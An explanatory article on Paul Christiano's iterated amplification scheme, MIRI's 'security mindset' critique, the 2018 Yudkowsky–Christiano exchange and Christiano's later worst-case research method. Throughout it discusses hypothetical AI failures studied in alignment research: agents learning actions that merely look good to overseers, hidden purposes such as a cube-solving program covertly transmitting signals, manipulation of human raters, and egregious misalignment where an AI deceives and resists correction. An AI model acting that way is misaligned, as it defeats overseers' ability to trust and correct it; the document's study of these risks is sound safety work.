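# MIRI's Critiques and Paul Christiano's Turn to Worst-Case Alignment Research

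## Iterated amplification and the demand for a security mindset

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers and users want. Between 2016 and 2022, Paul Christiano, one of the field's most influential researchers, went from working on a training scheme called iterated amplification to rejecting any training method if someone could describe a plausible way it would go badly wrong. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long asked for similar caution, which they called "security mindset". It is unclear whether their criticism caused the change, or how far the newer work would satisfy them.

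Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he came to lead the language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its output. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research nonprofit that he still leads. Wiblin's introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes ARC's project as a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

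Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000 and was a Senior Research Fellow there in 2017 (MIRI 2017). Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director for most of the period and later wrote some of its criticism of ARC's plans. In the 2010s MIRI worked largely on mathematical questions about idealized reasoners. Christiano wanted alignment methods for systems produced by ordinary machine learning. He also wanted the methods to be competitive, meaning that an aligned system should cost little more than the unaligned one it would replace and perform about as well.

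### Approval-directed training

Christiano's early work started from the worry that a powerful system given a slightly wrong goal may pursue it very capably and have a reason to hide the mistake. His alternative was to train on approval. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares the rating to a score from 1 to 5 for each action.

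The case for relying on approval is that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to work out that they would disapprove of an attempt to kill or manipulate them. Carelessness should also do less damage, because an apathetic overseer who rates actions superficially gets a half-hearted agent, whereas a badly specified goal might produce a hostile one.

How the overseer assigns ratings still matters a lot. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it is sound. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates a safe detour 0.995 and reserves 0 for a collapse, the agent takes the detour.

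A more serious difficulty is that an agent might learn actions that merely look good. Answering on Christiano's behalf, Zhu proposes training the agent to explain its actions to any level of detail, auditing those explanations at random, and punishing it severely for subversive ones. He compares this to a tax audit, in which false books tend not to add up. He concedes that the agent's explanations are not guaranteed to match its actual reasoning. He lists producing intelligible descriptions of arbitrary machine reasoning as a major open problem, and the one Christiano was then working on most.

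### Amplify, distill, repeat

Approval also limits what an agent can usefully do if its overseer has only ordinary human ability, because the agent acts only on what looks good to both of them. Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for raising the overseer's ability in step with the agent's.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train a model, X, with the help of a human expert, H. Amplify^H(X) denotes the team that H forms with several copies of X. Each round of training starts with amplification, in which H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H continues through k subquestions, then composes an answer A to Q. In the distillation step, supervised learning trains X to produce A directly from Q. Copies of the improved X then join H in the next round.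 To save human labour, the researchers also train a second model, H′, to imitate H's subquestions and final answers, and H′ generates most of the training data.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person can split this task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Each part splits further, down to questions a person can answer alone, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Training starts with these smallest questions, which the model learns to answer from human demonstrations. A person helped by copies of that model can then answer a slightly larger question, which the model learns to answer unaided. This process repeats until it covers the whole network.

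At first, X answers at random and H ignores it. But if H always asks three subquestions, then after ten rounds the model approximates a hierarchy with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, human judgments on its lowest level. Nobody ever assembles that hierarchy, since each round runs only one layer of it. Christiano and colleagues also expect the trained model to reach its answers in its own way, generally without following the decomposition that produced its training data. This helps efficiency, but people who understood every step of the team's work may still not understand the model that learned from it.

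The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network learned to predict the results of a long search that itself used the network. But Go has an external score, the outcome of the game, whereas in amplification the only standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the results.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. In one of them, the model is given a permutation σ, a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items, and must work out where item x ends up after n shuffles, for n below 64. H breaks the question down by halving the number of shuffles. To find σ⁶(x), H asks for y = σ³(x) and then for σ³(y). H can handle two or three shuffles without X by looking up the result of each single shuffle. Once X has learned those cases, H and copies of X can together handle 4 to 7 shuffles. After X learns those,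 they can handle 8 to 15, and two more doublings reach 63.

On all five problems, amplification performed nearly as well as a model trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 sample decompositions per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Some error passed upward, making the team slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because one correct answer depended on several others.

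These are good results for the narrow claim that the loop adds capability. A hand-coded algorithm took the human's role, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also had no bearing on alignment, because a model that gets a permutation wrong has made an error and nothing worse.

### The claim that alignment survives each round

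The safety argument for the scheme is an induction. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra (2018) starts with a model, A[0], that learns by closely imitating a human and is therefore, one hopes, aligned with that human. If a team of the human and several aligned models is itself aligned, and if distilling an aligned team produces an aligned model, then A[1] and every later model are aligned too. Cotra lists both conditions as necessary, along with a third condition that at least some people, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as able as themselves, can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. She does not think the three conditions are likely to be sufficient.

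Zhu describes how the condition on teams could fail even when every member means well. Suppose the operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another group, which does not know what the views are for, raises the figure by counting each view three times. Or a strange input, such as a weirdly compelling argument, might make a whole group of agents behave unpredictably. Christiano had two remedies in mind. "Reliability amplification" would combine agents that are right perhaps 80% of the time into a team that is right almost always, and "security amplification" would narrow the set of inputs that can make the team misbehave. He regarded the problem of preserving alignment through amplification as unsolved.

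Zhu also explains that most of the assurance of safety was supposed to come from audits, in which the amplified team inspects the reasoning of the newly distilled model, and not from repeated imitation alone, as is commonly assumed. Small losses of fidelity in imitation would presumably add up over a hundred rounds. The team should be able to audit the new model because distillation loses some ability, which leaves the model weaker than the team that trained it. Each round mainly has to preserve what Christiano calls corrigibility, rather than a full grasp of human values. Corrigibility is a strong caution about whether one is really helping, which leads an agent to check with its overseer when in doubt. Christiano suspected that this caution has a simple core and tends to reinforce itself. Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the agenda if that were false.

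### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

Yudkowsky's idea of how to argue for a system's safety came from computer security. He took the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier, whose essay *The Security Mindset* (2008) opens with a mail-order ant farm. The box contained no ants, only a card where the buyer could write an address, and Schneier's first thought was that the company would mail live ants to anyone he chose.

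Yudkowsky considers the ability to spot such tricks the easier half of the skill. He argued this in two fictional dialogues on MIRI's website, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* on 25 November 2017 and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* a day later. In them, Amber, a philanthropist, questions Coral, a security professional.

Coral begins by distinguishing security from ordinary debugging. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. The problem is hard because some process, which need not be malicious, is searching for rare states, including states the designer never thought of.

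Most good programmers respond by imagining attacks and blocking them, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. If a thief might read the password file, they hide the file or encrypt it. But the computer must then store the key somewhere, and the thief may find that too. Amber suggests that two secrets are safer than one, and Coral asks why not, then, use seven keys in seven places. But the thefts are not independent. Someone who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other keys are on the same disk.

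A designer with a security mindset would instead have the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. At login the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file can't log in with the hashes, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk. Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence, but wants the system to be secure even if that protection fails.

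More generally, Coral treats a system's security as resting on a story about why it is safe, and tries to remove assumptions from the story. Coral recommends writing the assumptions down as neutral facts and asking whether one believes them, though with little confidence that this exercise can teach the skill. It lets anyone see what the safety claim depends on and dispute each part. For example, one might assume that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (as hard to guess as a random pick from 2⁵⁰ possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. These assumptions are better than "nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope. The limit on tries rests on smaller facts: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts under a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these allow about 780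 billion tries, against roughly 1.1 quadrillion possible passwords.

Outside the fiction, Yudkowsky applied this to AI. Someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to improve very fast overnight while nobody was watching. He replied that instead of guessing the speed, the designer should make the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set amount until a programmer approves, so that it is safe at any speed. He wrote that he was trying to find assumptions of this kind for AI training, such as assumptions about which settings of a neural network's weights the training process can reach. He added that his own best example still had too much wishful language.

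*Logistic Success Curve* extends the standard from software to any complex new system under strong optimization pressure, whether the pressure comes from outside or inside. AI training would qualify, since it searches an enormous space of possible networks for ones that score well. Coral insists that nobody can add robustness afterwards, and estimates that a robust version of a novel project takes at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less. Coral adds that any method for building carefully at speed can become an even faster method for building carelessly. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's hope that alignment will take little extra time or resources.

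The dialogues work better as an explanation than as an argument. Yudkowsky wrote both parts, and Coral's evidence comes from passwords, operating systems and email. Machine learning plausibly resembles these in the ways that matter, but Coral mostly asserts it. Coral also admits that, even in software, people with security mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, and claims only that everyone else always fails once a system is at all complex.

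### Five demands

The list below is a reconstruction of what Yudkowsky was asking for, though parts of it are close to his own words. Neither dialogue contains a checklist, and Coral doubts that anyone could reduce the skill to one.

1. One concrete setup, with all its variables fixed at once. This is nearly Yudkowsky's wording, but it dates from 2018. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* he objects that he can see no "concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" on which the scheme works. The dialogues of 2017 contain no such demand.

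2. An active search for failures. Coral describes the custom in computer security of gathering to look for reasons why a new idea might not work. Making it a requirement for alignment proposals is a reconstruction. Coral also counts outside scrutiny as part of ordinary paranoia, so a proposal could pass this test and still fall well short of security mindset.

3. A short argument that failure cannot happen. Coral asks for "a simple, solid story about why the system is secure". The words "short" and "cannot" are a reconstruction, and "cannot" has to mean "cannot, if the assumptions hold", because Coral says that nobody with security mindset ever relaxes about the reasoning behind a system.

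4. Few assumptions, each of them examined. This is Yudkowsky's own demand, almost word for word. Coral speaks of "resting the story on as few assumptions as possible" and of asking whether one believes each of them. Coral adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

5. Robustness to failures that nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky supplies the idea, in Coral's warning about "previously unenvisioned execution paths", and the hashed password is his model of it. Stating it as a separate demand is a reconstruction.

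The 2018 amplification scheme did not meet the first of these demands, as those explaining it accepted. Cotra calls it a template, with slots for an amplifying and a distilling procedure that nobody had yet fully specified. Her condition that amplification must robustly preserve alignment also conflicts with the fourth demand. It has the same form as Amber's first assumption, that the login system works to keep attackers out, which Coral immediately rejects because it states the hoped-for result and none of the facts that would produce it. Yudkowsky had already challenged Christiano about such gaps in conversation, and in March 2018 he wrote down his objections.

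## Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to amplification and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky based his summary, dated 16 March 2018, on two written accounts of Christiano's scheme and several conversations, and warned that he might be attacking a straw version of it. MIRI published the text almost unedited, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky in many of them. He called all the difficulties legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's description of them, but not his description of what Christiano believed at the time.

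That month, Christiano invited this kind of criticism in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He especially wanted critics to show that the natural repairs to a problem would fail too. He also listed obstacles he thought might be fatal. Some parts of human thought might be too big to learn safely from a person yet impossible to split up safely, and corrigibility might be incoherent or too hard to learn. Much of the list overlaps with Yudkowsky's objections, so the two disagreed mainly about whether the problems were solvable.

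Yudkowsky's general complaint was about free variables. When he raised one difficulty, Christiano's answer seemed to make another worse. For example, Yudkowsky believed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But Christiano had told him that each simulated person could run for only a day, because training needs many labelled examples and nobody could collect enough month-long ones. The component agents were also supposed to be less capable than Christiano, and perhaps than an average human. Each answer might be reasonable alone, but Yudkowsky wanted one set of answers that worked together. Christiano did not supply one, and said that nobody was claiming to be done with the alignment problem.

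### Aligned parts and the alignment of the whole

Amplification is safe only if good behaviour in the parts carries over to the whole. Yudkowsky used a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room to argue that it does not in general. In the original, someone who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole produces sensible Chinese. Searle concluded that the room does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, but that the person has no way to make the room's restaurant orders reflect their own taste in food.

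Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a system of people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody understanding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and reports that Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate. He argued that if good people operate the parts of a computer running an AI they don't understand, their goodness doesn't affect the AI's decisions. Letting them break the rules when they see fit doesn't help, because they can't tell whether the computation serves a good or evil purpose. Yudkowsky therefore asked for a narrower, true assumption on which the system's alignment could rest.

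Christiano answered that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, and that he was not inferring that a whole is aligned because its parts are. He hoped to build weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no problematic optimization, and repeat. This is narrower than the assumption Yudkowsky attacked, but it depends on knowing which optimization is problematic, and Christiano listed the need to understand that better among his open difficulties. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that there is obviously pressure towards misalignment, since even human employees have different interests from their employers. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove that pressure and had not claimed to have done so. He named three sources of pressure he was still struggling with: optimization that people do deliberately to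 stay competitive, selection among ideas that spread through the group, and harmful goal-seeking that sometimes arises in the imitated humans themselves.

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that an amplification system could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a way to train neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing the full table of them. He wanted a task with no simple everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people a rough idea of a second derivative, but no similar metaphor would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Each agent in his test starts out knowing arithmetic, can get as far as algebra in a day, and is then terminated. Yudkowsky could not see how such agents would invent the method unless they were in effect running an AI whose workings they did not understand. He also wasn't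 sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

Yudkowsky also worried that the group, if it did become capable, might start searching for whatever makes its members report high approval. A search much smarter than the members would probably find ways to manipulate them, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that amplification works only if capability can grow without it. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed.

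Eric Langlois used computer science to raise a similar worry in an entry that won $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems*. He considered a version of amplification in which each agent sees very little of the input, so that no harmful input can corrupt it. He observed that the framework is Turing complete, meaning that with the right instructions it can carry out any computation. An attacker might therefore find an input that makes the group run a program of the attacker's choosing, even if no single agent sees anything wrong. Limiting what each agent sees could also make such an attack harder for the group to notice. Christiano thought this was a useful intuition for why security amplification may be harder than people expect. Langlois acknowledged that his argument doesn't establish that any particular group of agents would be vulnerable.

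Amplification also lacks the external score that Go programs train against, and Yudkowsky argued that this limits how capable it can become. He imagined a Go-playing network trained without any rule for who wins, whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it for another 200, and repeats. If the original network would eventually stop improving, this procedure stops improving too, because nothing outside the network measures its play. Amplification could therefore get only as far as the people being amplified would by thinking indefinitely. Christiano accepted this limit but did not think it was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

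In the comments, one reader doubted that a year of first-rate scientific reasoning could be decomposed among short-lived agents without turning them into "human transistors". Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, could match one scientist thinking for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, but was much more doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. A scientist can absorb earlier findings and add to them in a week but not in ten minutes, so with ten-minute turns the understanding has to be spread across people who each hold a fragment.

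Christiano thought knowledge might be spread across several people. One person could represent constraint A and another constraint B, while a third reasons about a theory defined as whatever satisfies both. He believed people can distribute any knowledge they can write down formally, including calculus. He conceded that some skills exist only in the wiring of a trained person's brain and can't be accessed through short exchanges of messages. The group would need a way to relearn those skills from data. This doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about hidden goals, because a theory the group adopts for its good predictions might itself contain something that pursues goals. Christiano hoped the group could inspect a theory for this, provided the inspection can also be broken into small pieces.

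Christiano also saw a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like designing Hessian-free optimization without acting as transistors. If so, he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. None had appeared when a reader asked about them two years later. Christiano saw reasonable progress on easier physics problems but admitted that it was much slower than he had hoped. The delay is some evidence for Yudkowsky's side of this dispute, though slow progress does not show that the task is impossible.

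### X-and-only-X

Yudkowsky called his next objection the X-and-only-X problem. It applies to most training methods, though amplification initially looked to him like a way around it. Often people want a result optimized for a property X and for nothing else. It is easy to check that the result has X, but much harder to check that it was optimized only for X.

Yudkowsky's example is a request for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can run the program, see whether it solves cubes and count its moves, so it is easy to turn X into a training score. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals, and it would still solve the cube and get the same score. Nobody can write an equally simple score for "solves the cube and has no hidden purpose", because there are too many possible hidden purposes. Yudkowsky thought this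 gives careless developers an advantage, because they can train on the simple score straight away while a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. He counted it among a class of difficulties that would very plausibly add two years to the careful team's work.

Christiano described the mechanism a little differently. Training selects the agent only for X, but the agent may turn out to be pursuing Y, with actions that serve both X and Y. On his account, the unwanted purpose is in the agent itself, and an overseer who could examine the agent's reasoning might find it.

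Exact imitation was the part of amplification that most interested Yudkowsky. He thought it would avoid the whole problem, because a perfect copy of a person's behaviour has exactly the same properties as the original. He was willing to call Christiano "reasonably aligned" and to trust him with enormous power, expecting him to give it back. But Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible, and he was not relying on it.

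### Informed oversight and reliability

He proposed to solve X-and-only-X in two steps, each of which became a problem that his approach had to solve. The first is informed oversight, in which an overseer has to recognize when an agent has chosen an action in order to produce an undesirable effect Y. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem for a weaker agent A that produces an output y, and a stronger overseer B that gives A a reward B(y). B cares about the output's true value, U(y). If A cannot predict which way B's estimates will err, then from A's point of view maximizing B(y) is the same as maximizing U(y), so A has an incentive to do its best. But this is difficult to arrange even when B is smarter than A, because A may know things that B doesn't about how it made the output. For instance, an overseer who asks for original art may be unable to tell it from a copy of a painting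 the overseer has never seen.

Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to be more capable than the agent it oversaw and to have some access to that agent's thinking. The agent could, for example, share some of its network weights with a second agent trained to explain what the first was doing. He expected amplification to produce the smarter overseer.

The second problem is reliability. An agent might behave well on all its training data but disastrously in a rare or unfamiliar situation. Christiano was considering three techniques. In adversarial training, an opponent searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and developers train the model on them. Verification would produce a proof that no such inputs exist, and transparency would let developers see from the model's internal workings what it might do. All three have obvious gaps. For example, an opponent can miss failures,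 and a proof requires someone to specify what counts as a failure.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either informed oversight or reliability turned out to be impossible. He described both problems as hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. His approach needed solutions to both, and it also needed amplification to work and the argument by induction to hold at every round.

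Rohin Shah, who summarized the exchange in his Alignment Newsletter, worried most about whether people can decompose important tasks and about the loss of safety when imitation is imperfect. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers developed strong tools for interpreting models, but much less optimistic if it also required verification, which he thought unlikely to scale far enough.

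Other researchers continued to use a similar division of the problem. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting alignment into two problems, giving a good training signal and avoiding catastrophes. Ziegler and his colleagues worked on the second in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to filter out text in which someone gets injured, and built a tool that helped people find such text that the classifier would let through. Their work applied adversarial training, the first of Christiano's three techniques, to a mild stand-in for catastrophe.

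### How exact the imitation has to be

Christiano had given up on perfect imitation, so it matters how quickly safety degrades as imitation gets worse. Yudkowsky thought this depends on the kind of error. If developers knew for certain that the imitation behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, they would have a pretty good guarantee of safety, because a slightly less intelligent Christiano still wouldn't hide a transmitter in a Rubik's Cube program. But if they knew only that the output was numerically close to a human's, the guarantee would quickly disappear, because a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes.

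The worst case Yudkowsky considered was an imitation that people can't tell apart from a human. Such an imitation is guaranteed to lack only the bad properties that people can detect, and he thought the undetectable ones cover "an enormous amount of lethal territory". For the same reason, he didn't think people could make a superintelligence's output safe by inspecting it.

He also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that imitates people exactly would need every human ability on top of its own, so Yudkowsky concluded it would have to be a superintelligence.

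That creates two problems for a scheme built on exact imitation. There might be a dangerous delay between the first AI that can cause a catastrophe and the first that can imitate people well enough. The imitator would also be a powerful unaligned system before amplification had made anything safe. If developers could already direct such a system safely to imitate people, they would have solved much of the alignment problem by other means. Otherwise, Yudkowsky thought, they would have to isolate it completely. It could not even choose which questions to ask about human behaviour and would have to learn passively from examples.

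A less capable imitator would be less dangerous, but Yudkowsky doubted that an imitator could be weak enough to be safe and still accurate enough for amplification to work. It seemed to him that even imitating people of IQ 90 for a day would take a very powerful AI, if the copies had to stay intelligent and well-meaning inside a strange bureaucracy. The system would also have to imitate whole amplified groups of people.

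Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He wanted imitations that might "mess up all over the place" but definitely did no problematic optimization, so that they could be much less capable than a human and still be aligned. He acknowledged that this answers the objection only if he has good solutions to informed oversight and reliability.

### How many samples it takes to catch a bad predictor

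Yudkowsky remembered an earlier proposal for getting honest imitation from untrusted AI systems. Developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour, different enough that at least one would happen to have faithful prediction as its only goal. They would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, check what a human does there, and discard the predictors that were wrong. If all million have to run, the system is about a million times slower than a single predictor.

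He also calculated how much human data this would take. Suppose the amplified group sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker can corrupt the final output by interfering with a billion of them. If a bad predictor gives each of those billion messages a one-in-a-million chance of coming out harmful, about a thousand harmful messages get through on average.

The predictor's probabilities have to add up to 1, so it must take the 0.0001% it gives to harmful messages away from the messages a human might really send. An honest predictor doesn't do this. Whenever the developers sample a real human message, the bad predictor has therefore given it a slightly lower probability than the honest one did. In the figures that MIRI published with the exchange, the ratio between the two is

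999,999 / 1,000,000 = 1 − 10⁻⁶.

One sample changes the relative odds by log₂(999,999/1,000,000), or about −0.0000014 bits, which is almost nothing. After n samples the odds on the bad predictor, relative to the honest one, have fallen by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million samples multiply the odds by 1/e, or about 0.37. Reaching odds of 1000:1 against the bad predictor takes about 1,000,000 × ln 1000, or 6.9 million, samples, which Yudkowsky rounds to seven million. Each sample is a human thinking for a day, so this comes to about 19,000 years of human thought.

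With a million predictors, some bad ones can also gain an advantage by betting heavily on events that are as uncertain as coin flips, with half of them betting each way. A predictor that bets everything and wins doubles its odds relative to the honest predictor, and one that loses is eliminated. After ten such bets, about one in 1,024 has won every time, which leaves roughly a thousand bad predictors, each with about a thousandfold advantage. Seven million samples cancel that advantage, and another seven million restore the 1,000:1 odds against each of them, which gives Yudkowsky's total of 14 million.

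Even this may be too low on his own assumptions. If the honest predictor started with the same weight as each of the others, the thousand survivors together would still have about as much weight as it does after 14 million samples. It would take around 21 million samples for the honest predictor to outweigh all of them combined by 1000:1. Yudkowsky suspected that 14 million samples might be needed for every bad predictor, which would be 14 trillion for a million predictors. He was unsure about this, and also saw no way to compare the predictors' full tables of probabilities without an impossible amount of computation.

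Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, O(1) samples per bad predictor would be enough, meaning a number that stays below some fixed limit as the problem grows. A million bad predictors might then take a few million samples in total. The difference matters even more for a subtler attacker, because in Yudkowsky's calculation a predictor that lies a thousand times less often takes a thousand times as many samples to catch. Christiano said that "we are good at tricky math problems", but he did not give a construction or say which assumptions he had in mind.

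Christiano no longer favoured using a large ensemble of predictors, so this part of the dispute mattered less than the size of the numbers implies. He told Yudkowsky that he had mentioned the ensemble only as one possible way to solve the problem. He had since become pessimistic even about a version that uses less computation by representing the predictors implicitly instead of running each one, partly because a million predictors would not be enough. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, he credited this pessimism to a construction by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, and to discussions with people at MIRI, which had persuaded him that getting an honest predictor takes a fairly large number of extra bits of information. Yudkowsky's calculation still illustrates well why testing for rare bad behaviour takes so many resources, whatever the method.

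### What would have changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky ended by listing what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification. Developers would have to be able to build AI that learns good enough imitations, including imitations of amplified groups, before unaligned AI ends the world. The imitations must robustly preserve the goodness of the people they copy. Together they must be capable of a pivotal act, meaning an action big enough to prevent the danger from other AI projects, and the alignment of the parts must determine how the whole behaves. Finally, developers would need either one powerful AI that they can trust to imitate faithfully, or a way to get faithful imitation from many AIs that they can't trust.

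He set limits on how many people and how much computing the last option could require. He thought that vetting even 100 people as trustworthy enough to take part was a huge demand. He would accept millions of participants only with a political plan he could believe in, and he did not expect good governments to run complicated alignment projects of that size. He could accept something like a 20-to-1 slowdown in computing, but not a million-to-one slowdown.

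Christiano was stricter than Yudkowsky about speed. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed", because he wanted methods that were competitive. He would therefore reject some schemes as too slow that Yudkowsky would accept. He was less strict about the number of people required, and did not think that needing a million would rule the project out. Both men considered the disagreement mainly technical, and Yudkowsky wanted to set aside the questions about government in case they made it look political.

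### Agent foundations and the evolution analogy

Christiano also questioned whether MIRI's own research would do any better. He argued that anyone who trains large machine learning systems faces several of the problems Yudkowsky had raised, including X-and-only-X and "optimization daemons", which are unwanted goal-seeking processes that arise inside a trained system. MIRI's agent foundations programme studied questions such as how an agent can trust the successors it builds and how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Christiano expected this work to help at least a little, but he did not think it would make the main problems qualitatively easier. To him it looked "like procrastinating on the key difficulties". He preferred to work through philosophical questions as they came up in a concrete plan.

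Christiano could see agent foundations solving these problems mainly if researchers planned to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether. He considered that a serious handicap and would accept it only if he became quite pessimistic about the direct approach. He felt he was making continuous progress and thought researchers had not tried the direct approach for nearly long enough to give up on it. In *Prize for probable problems*, however, he listed as a potentially fatal obstacle that amplification might not avoid the fundamental problems MIRI studied.

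A commenter under Yudkowsky's post replied that Soares expected aligned AI, if anyone managed to build it, to combine ordinary machine learning with parts that look quite different. On this view, the important question was whether the machine learning methods of 2018 could solve the central difficulties. The commenter quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky explained his pessimism with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection optimized human ancestors for spreading their genes and produced general intelligence, but people have hundreds of other goals instead of an explicit goal of spreading their genes. Yudkowsky expected that if developers used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to push a system to do X until it became generally intelligent, the system would likewise not have X as its explicit goal.

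Christiano accepted that the analogy shows there is a problem but doubted that it says much about how hard the problem is. He gave three reasons:

- Evolution made no attempt to prevent this kind of failure. Developers who want an AI to care about X can train it on situations where X conflicts with other likely goals, or where the AI appears to be unobserved. They can also try to work out what it is thinking and use that to design harder tests.

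- Developers can use a system nearly as smart as the one they are training to help oversee it. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky and Soares tended to assume a huge gap in intelligence between the two, which he considered unreasonable even if amplification fails.

- Training an AI to be corrigible is more like breeding an animal for docility than like breeding it to care about something complicated. He saw a reasonable chance that humans could already breed docile superhumans with fairly basic methods.

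The first of these is the strongest, and the commenter agreed that it weakens the analogy. The second assumes the earlier system is aligned, so it still depends on alignment surviving each round of training. The third depends on corrigibility being a simple trait to select for, which Christiano suspected but had not shown. The commenter thought the docility comparison was closely connected to the two sides' real disagreement.

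Yudkowsky thought his objections together meant that amplification can't produce an aligned powerful AI unless someone already has an aligned superintelligence. He considered this a much deeper problem than a few missing insights. Christiano had the impression that Yudkowsky thought these problems were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, but Christiano did not clearly see why. Neither man changed his overall position in the exchange, and it is uncertain whether it affected Christiano's later research.

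But Yudkowsky did not think it unusual for an alignment proposal to be in this state. He couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would succeed in aligning an AI either, and he considered it a large and rare achievement to have an idea that squarely addresses even one of the difficulties. He thought Christiano's insight about trustworthy imitation might someday prove vital. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use, and wished that amount were larger.

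## From amplification to a worst-case test, 2018 to 2021

In March 2021, three years after his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano published *My research methodology*, a general account of how he looks for alignment methods. It discusses three proposals, the second of which is amplification. He judged each one inadequate once he could describe a plausible way for it to end in disaster. He had believed since early 2018 that amplification needed more fundamental ingredients.

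### Proposals and failure stories

Christiano wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most possible techniques for avoiding this depend on facts that nobody yet knows, such as what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how this changes as they grow. Christiano thought it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment however those facts turn out, so he looked for a competitive training algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment.

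This is a much stricter standard than requiring a method that will probably work, and he accepted that it may be impossible to meet. But he saw three ways it might make research easier. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than predicting how the algorithm will behave in practice. Researchers can work with simple or extreme toy cases, because the algorithm has to handle those too. And an algorithm that avoids a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working even if nobody can foresee what AI will look like or how fast it will advance.

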